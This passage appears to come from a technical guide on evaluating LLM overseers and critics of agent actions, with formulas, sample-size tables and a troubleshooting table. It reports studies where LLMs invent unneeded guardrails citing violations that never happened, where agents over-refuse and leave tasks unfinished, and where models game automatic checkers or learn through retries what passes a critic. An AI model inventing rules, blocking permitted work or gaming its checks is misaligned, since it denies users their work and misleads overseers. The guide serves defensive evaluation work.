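Stronger critics removed most of the loss. Du and colleagues tried seven critics on up to six datasets, and every result for a 14-billion-parameter critic was within 0.012 of random search. But a larger critic, with 70 billion parameters, was still worse than random search on five of the six datasets, by up to 0.031.

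One experiment tested which errors matter by replacing some or all of a good search rule's choices with random or deliberately bad ones. Random choices lowered AUC by less than 0.005, even when they replaced every original choice. Deliberately bad choices could do much more damage, but on the main datasets they did little harm until they made up 60% to 90% of all choices. Random choices do less damage because they can still find a good option, while a critic that steers away from good options keeps wasting rounds.

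Du and colleagues describe this with a simple model. In each round, the critic has a probability q of giving competent advice, which is worth as much as taking the best of m random tries. It has a probability β of giving advice that wastes the round. Otherwise its choice is random. On average, T rounds are then worth

T × (1 + q(m − 1) − β)

random tries. The critic can help only if this is more than T, which means

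q(m − 1) > β

Suppose q is 0.3 and m is 3, so the left side is 0.6. If β is 0.4, eight rounds are worth 9.6 random tries. If β is 0.7, they are worth only 7.2, and the designer would do better without the critic.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a benefit. If half of all configurations are good and both q and β are 0.3, the critic's choice is good 46% of the time and a random one 50% of the time. Good options are so common here that taking the best of three adds too little to make up for the wasted rounds.

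The formula is not enough to certify an overseer. In automated machine learning, a bad choice wastes only one round, because the system measures the result and keeps the best configuration so far. An overseer carries out its choice, so a mistake such as deleting a folder may be permanent. Random errors by an overseer can therefore do serious harm, even though they did almost none in these experiments. The comparison with unguided choice still applies to overseers, as does the warning about systematic errors.

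In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found a similar pattern in 58 studies of LLMs that learn from automatic checkers. In one study, a model scored 72% on a math test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the trigger "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Task agents in a retry loop could learn to exploit an overseer's critic in the same way, so a test should include the retries and feedback the overseer will use.

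### Guards against failures that never happened

Some systems also let an LLM rewrite the rules around an agent. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an LLM would add unnecessary rules. They showed five LLMs records of a simple board game and asked them which guards to switch on. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule", but the game's move generator could not produce any.

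When Wang and colleagues inserted real violations, the LLMs switched this guard on in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and the records had no notable pattern, they never switched it on. But when some games repeated a square, which was also legal, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not happened. Many board games do have rules about repeated positions. Eleven of the 15 cases came from one LLM, so the rate for another LLM could be very different.

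Adding a sentence that said the listed rules were complete stopped these inventions. So did replacing the instruction that described the games as failing with a neutral one. Patterns that did not resemble a familiar rule never caused the problem.

The neutral instruction was not enough when the LLMs could keep adding guards over several rounds. The table shows how often the unneeded guard was present after four rounds under three ways of accepting changes.

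| When the system accepts new guards | Runs with the unneeded guard |
|---|---|
| The score does not get worse | 11 of 60 |
| The score improves | 2 of 60 |
| The LLM cites a real failure that the guard prevents, and a program confirms it | 0 of 60 |

The counts for the first two methods are not directly comparable, because the first method used records without any failures and the second used records that included some. The second method accepted the unneeded guard alongside useful ones that raised the score. The third method rejected the unneeded guard and still accepted the useful ones in all 60 runs.

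An overseer that rewrites its own rules should therefore have to cite a recorded incident for each new rule. Something other than the LLM should confirm that the incident happened and that the rule would have prevented it. The designer should test rules one at a time and replay past harmless actions to see which ones each rule would block. An unneeded rule on a server could stop legitimate cleanup, even though the unneeded guard in the game changed nothing.

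Dai and Wang's guardrails show that learned rules can work when such evidence supports them. They condensed 461 reviewed failures into 15 guardrails, each linked to the failures it came from. On new tasks, the share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Each task contained a step designed to cause trouble, so the benefit in ordinary work may be smaller. Dai and Wang name unnecessary refusals as the main limitation.

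### How many replacements to test

The 95% upper limit used earlier for unselected drafts, 3 divided by the number of clean tests, also applies to independent replacements. If 300 replacements are all harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 replacements, all harmless. The table also gives the numbers needed if the test finds some harm.

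| Upper limit on the harm rate | No harmful replacements | One harmful replacement | Two harmful replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 tests | about 475 tests | about 630 tests |
| 0.1% | 3,000 tests | about 4,750 tests | about 6,300 tests |

These tests use the actions the overseer selects, so they need fewer runs than tests of unselected drafts, which have to allow for the worst possible critic. But their results hold only for the critic and amount of search tested.

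Showing that one version causes less harm than another takes many more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a designer needs about 3,700 trials of each version (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). For rare harms, the designer may have to settle for an upper limit on the chosen version's harm rate and use the comparison to measure more common outcomes, such as task completion.

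Similar tests also count for less than independent ones. Kaur gives a standard approximation for the number of independent tests that a clustered sample is worth:

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 300 replacements come from 30 servers, with ten on each and a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 158 independent tests, which raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.9%. A series of retries should count as one test, because each attempt depends on the one before.

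The same calculation works for each kind of action. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that in drug testing it can set separate limits for patients of different ages or sexes. If only 20 of the 300 replacements were deletions and none was found to be harmful, the test shows only that fewer than about 14% of deletions are harmful.

Even 3,000 replacements with no detected harm on tidy servers provide little evidence about how the overseer will perform on servers full of old links. A designer should also check that the test can detect harm, for example by running it with a critic deliberately altered to favor linked directories. If the test finds no harm from the overseer with that critic, it is missing harm that is there.

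### Signs of too much search or too much caution

Blocking most unsafe actions doesn't mean that tasks end well, as the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested agents on simulated airline and retail customer service. Safety checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. This could be because the checks blocked too much or because the agents were too weak to do the tasks safely. Comparing the results with the version that has no overseer helps distinguish these two causes.

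| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's score rises with more candidates while true outcomes get worse | Overoptimization | Return to the number of candidates that gave the best outcomes |
| Full search does worse than one unselected replacement | The critic systematically favors bad actions | Block or ask a person until a better critic passes the test |
| Later attempts do more harm than first ones | Feedback teaches the agent what passes | Allow fewer retries and give facts about the system, not about the score |
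| The overseer steps in, but the system still fails | The critic overestimates recovery, as ReGuard's did | Step in earlier, or test the recovery before relying on it |
| Even the ideal selector rarely finds a good replacement | The reference distribution has poor coverage | Improve the source of candidates |
| Tasks that succeed without the overseer fail with it | False alarms, or badly timed interruptions | Require stronger evidence before stepping in, especially in the first steps |
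| Few unsafe actions run, but few tasks finish | The agent cannot find another way after a block | Offer tested repairs, or ask a person sooner |
| People approve nearly everything the overseer refers to them | The safety threshold is too strict for that kind of action | Relax it for that kind of action and test again |
| No confirmed incident supports a rule the overseer wrote | The overseer invented the failure | Remove the rule |

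The last remedy applies only to rules the overseer wrote for itself. A rule that people wrote to protect the only backup should stay even if nothing has ever triggered it.

An overseer can be too cautious and search too much at the same time, since every false alarm starts an unnecessary search.

### When to test again

Even an unchanged overseer needs a new test when the task agent changes. Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that badly hurt one agent's performance and barely affected another's. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that recognized 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Upgrading the task agent could therefore make an overseer less reliable.

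New tools can introduce harms that earlier tests did not include. If an overseer that could only move files gains a tool for deleting them, its earlier record provides almost no evidence about deletions. Earlier tests also become weak evidence when the overseer moves to another kind of work. Vasudev and colleagues warn that a pilot on question answering probably won't predict results on coding tasks.

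A larger budget also needs a new test, whether it allows more candidates, more retries or a deeper search, because results can get better or worse. In one experiment, Du and colleagues found that the loss of 0.245 disappeared when the search could choose from 250 configurations over 20 rounds, but they could not tell which of the two changes was responsible. An overseer could equally cross its hacking threshold when its budget grows from 10 candidates to 30.

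Checking a change to the critic, its prompt or its safety threshold takes less work if the designer has kept the results for every candidate. The new critic can score the stored candidates, and the designer can look up the results of its choices. Du and colleagues used stored results to test additional critics without retraining the predictive models. The designer still has to run new tasks if the change affects what the task agent proposes next, as it does whenever the agent receives the critic's feedback.
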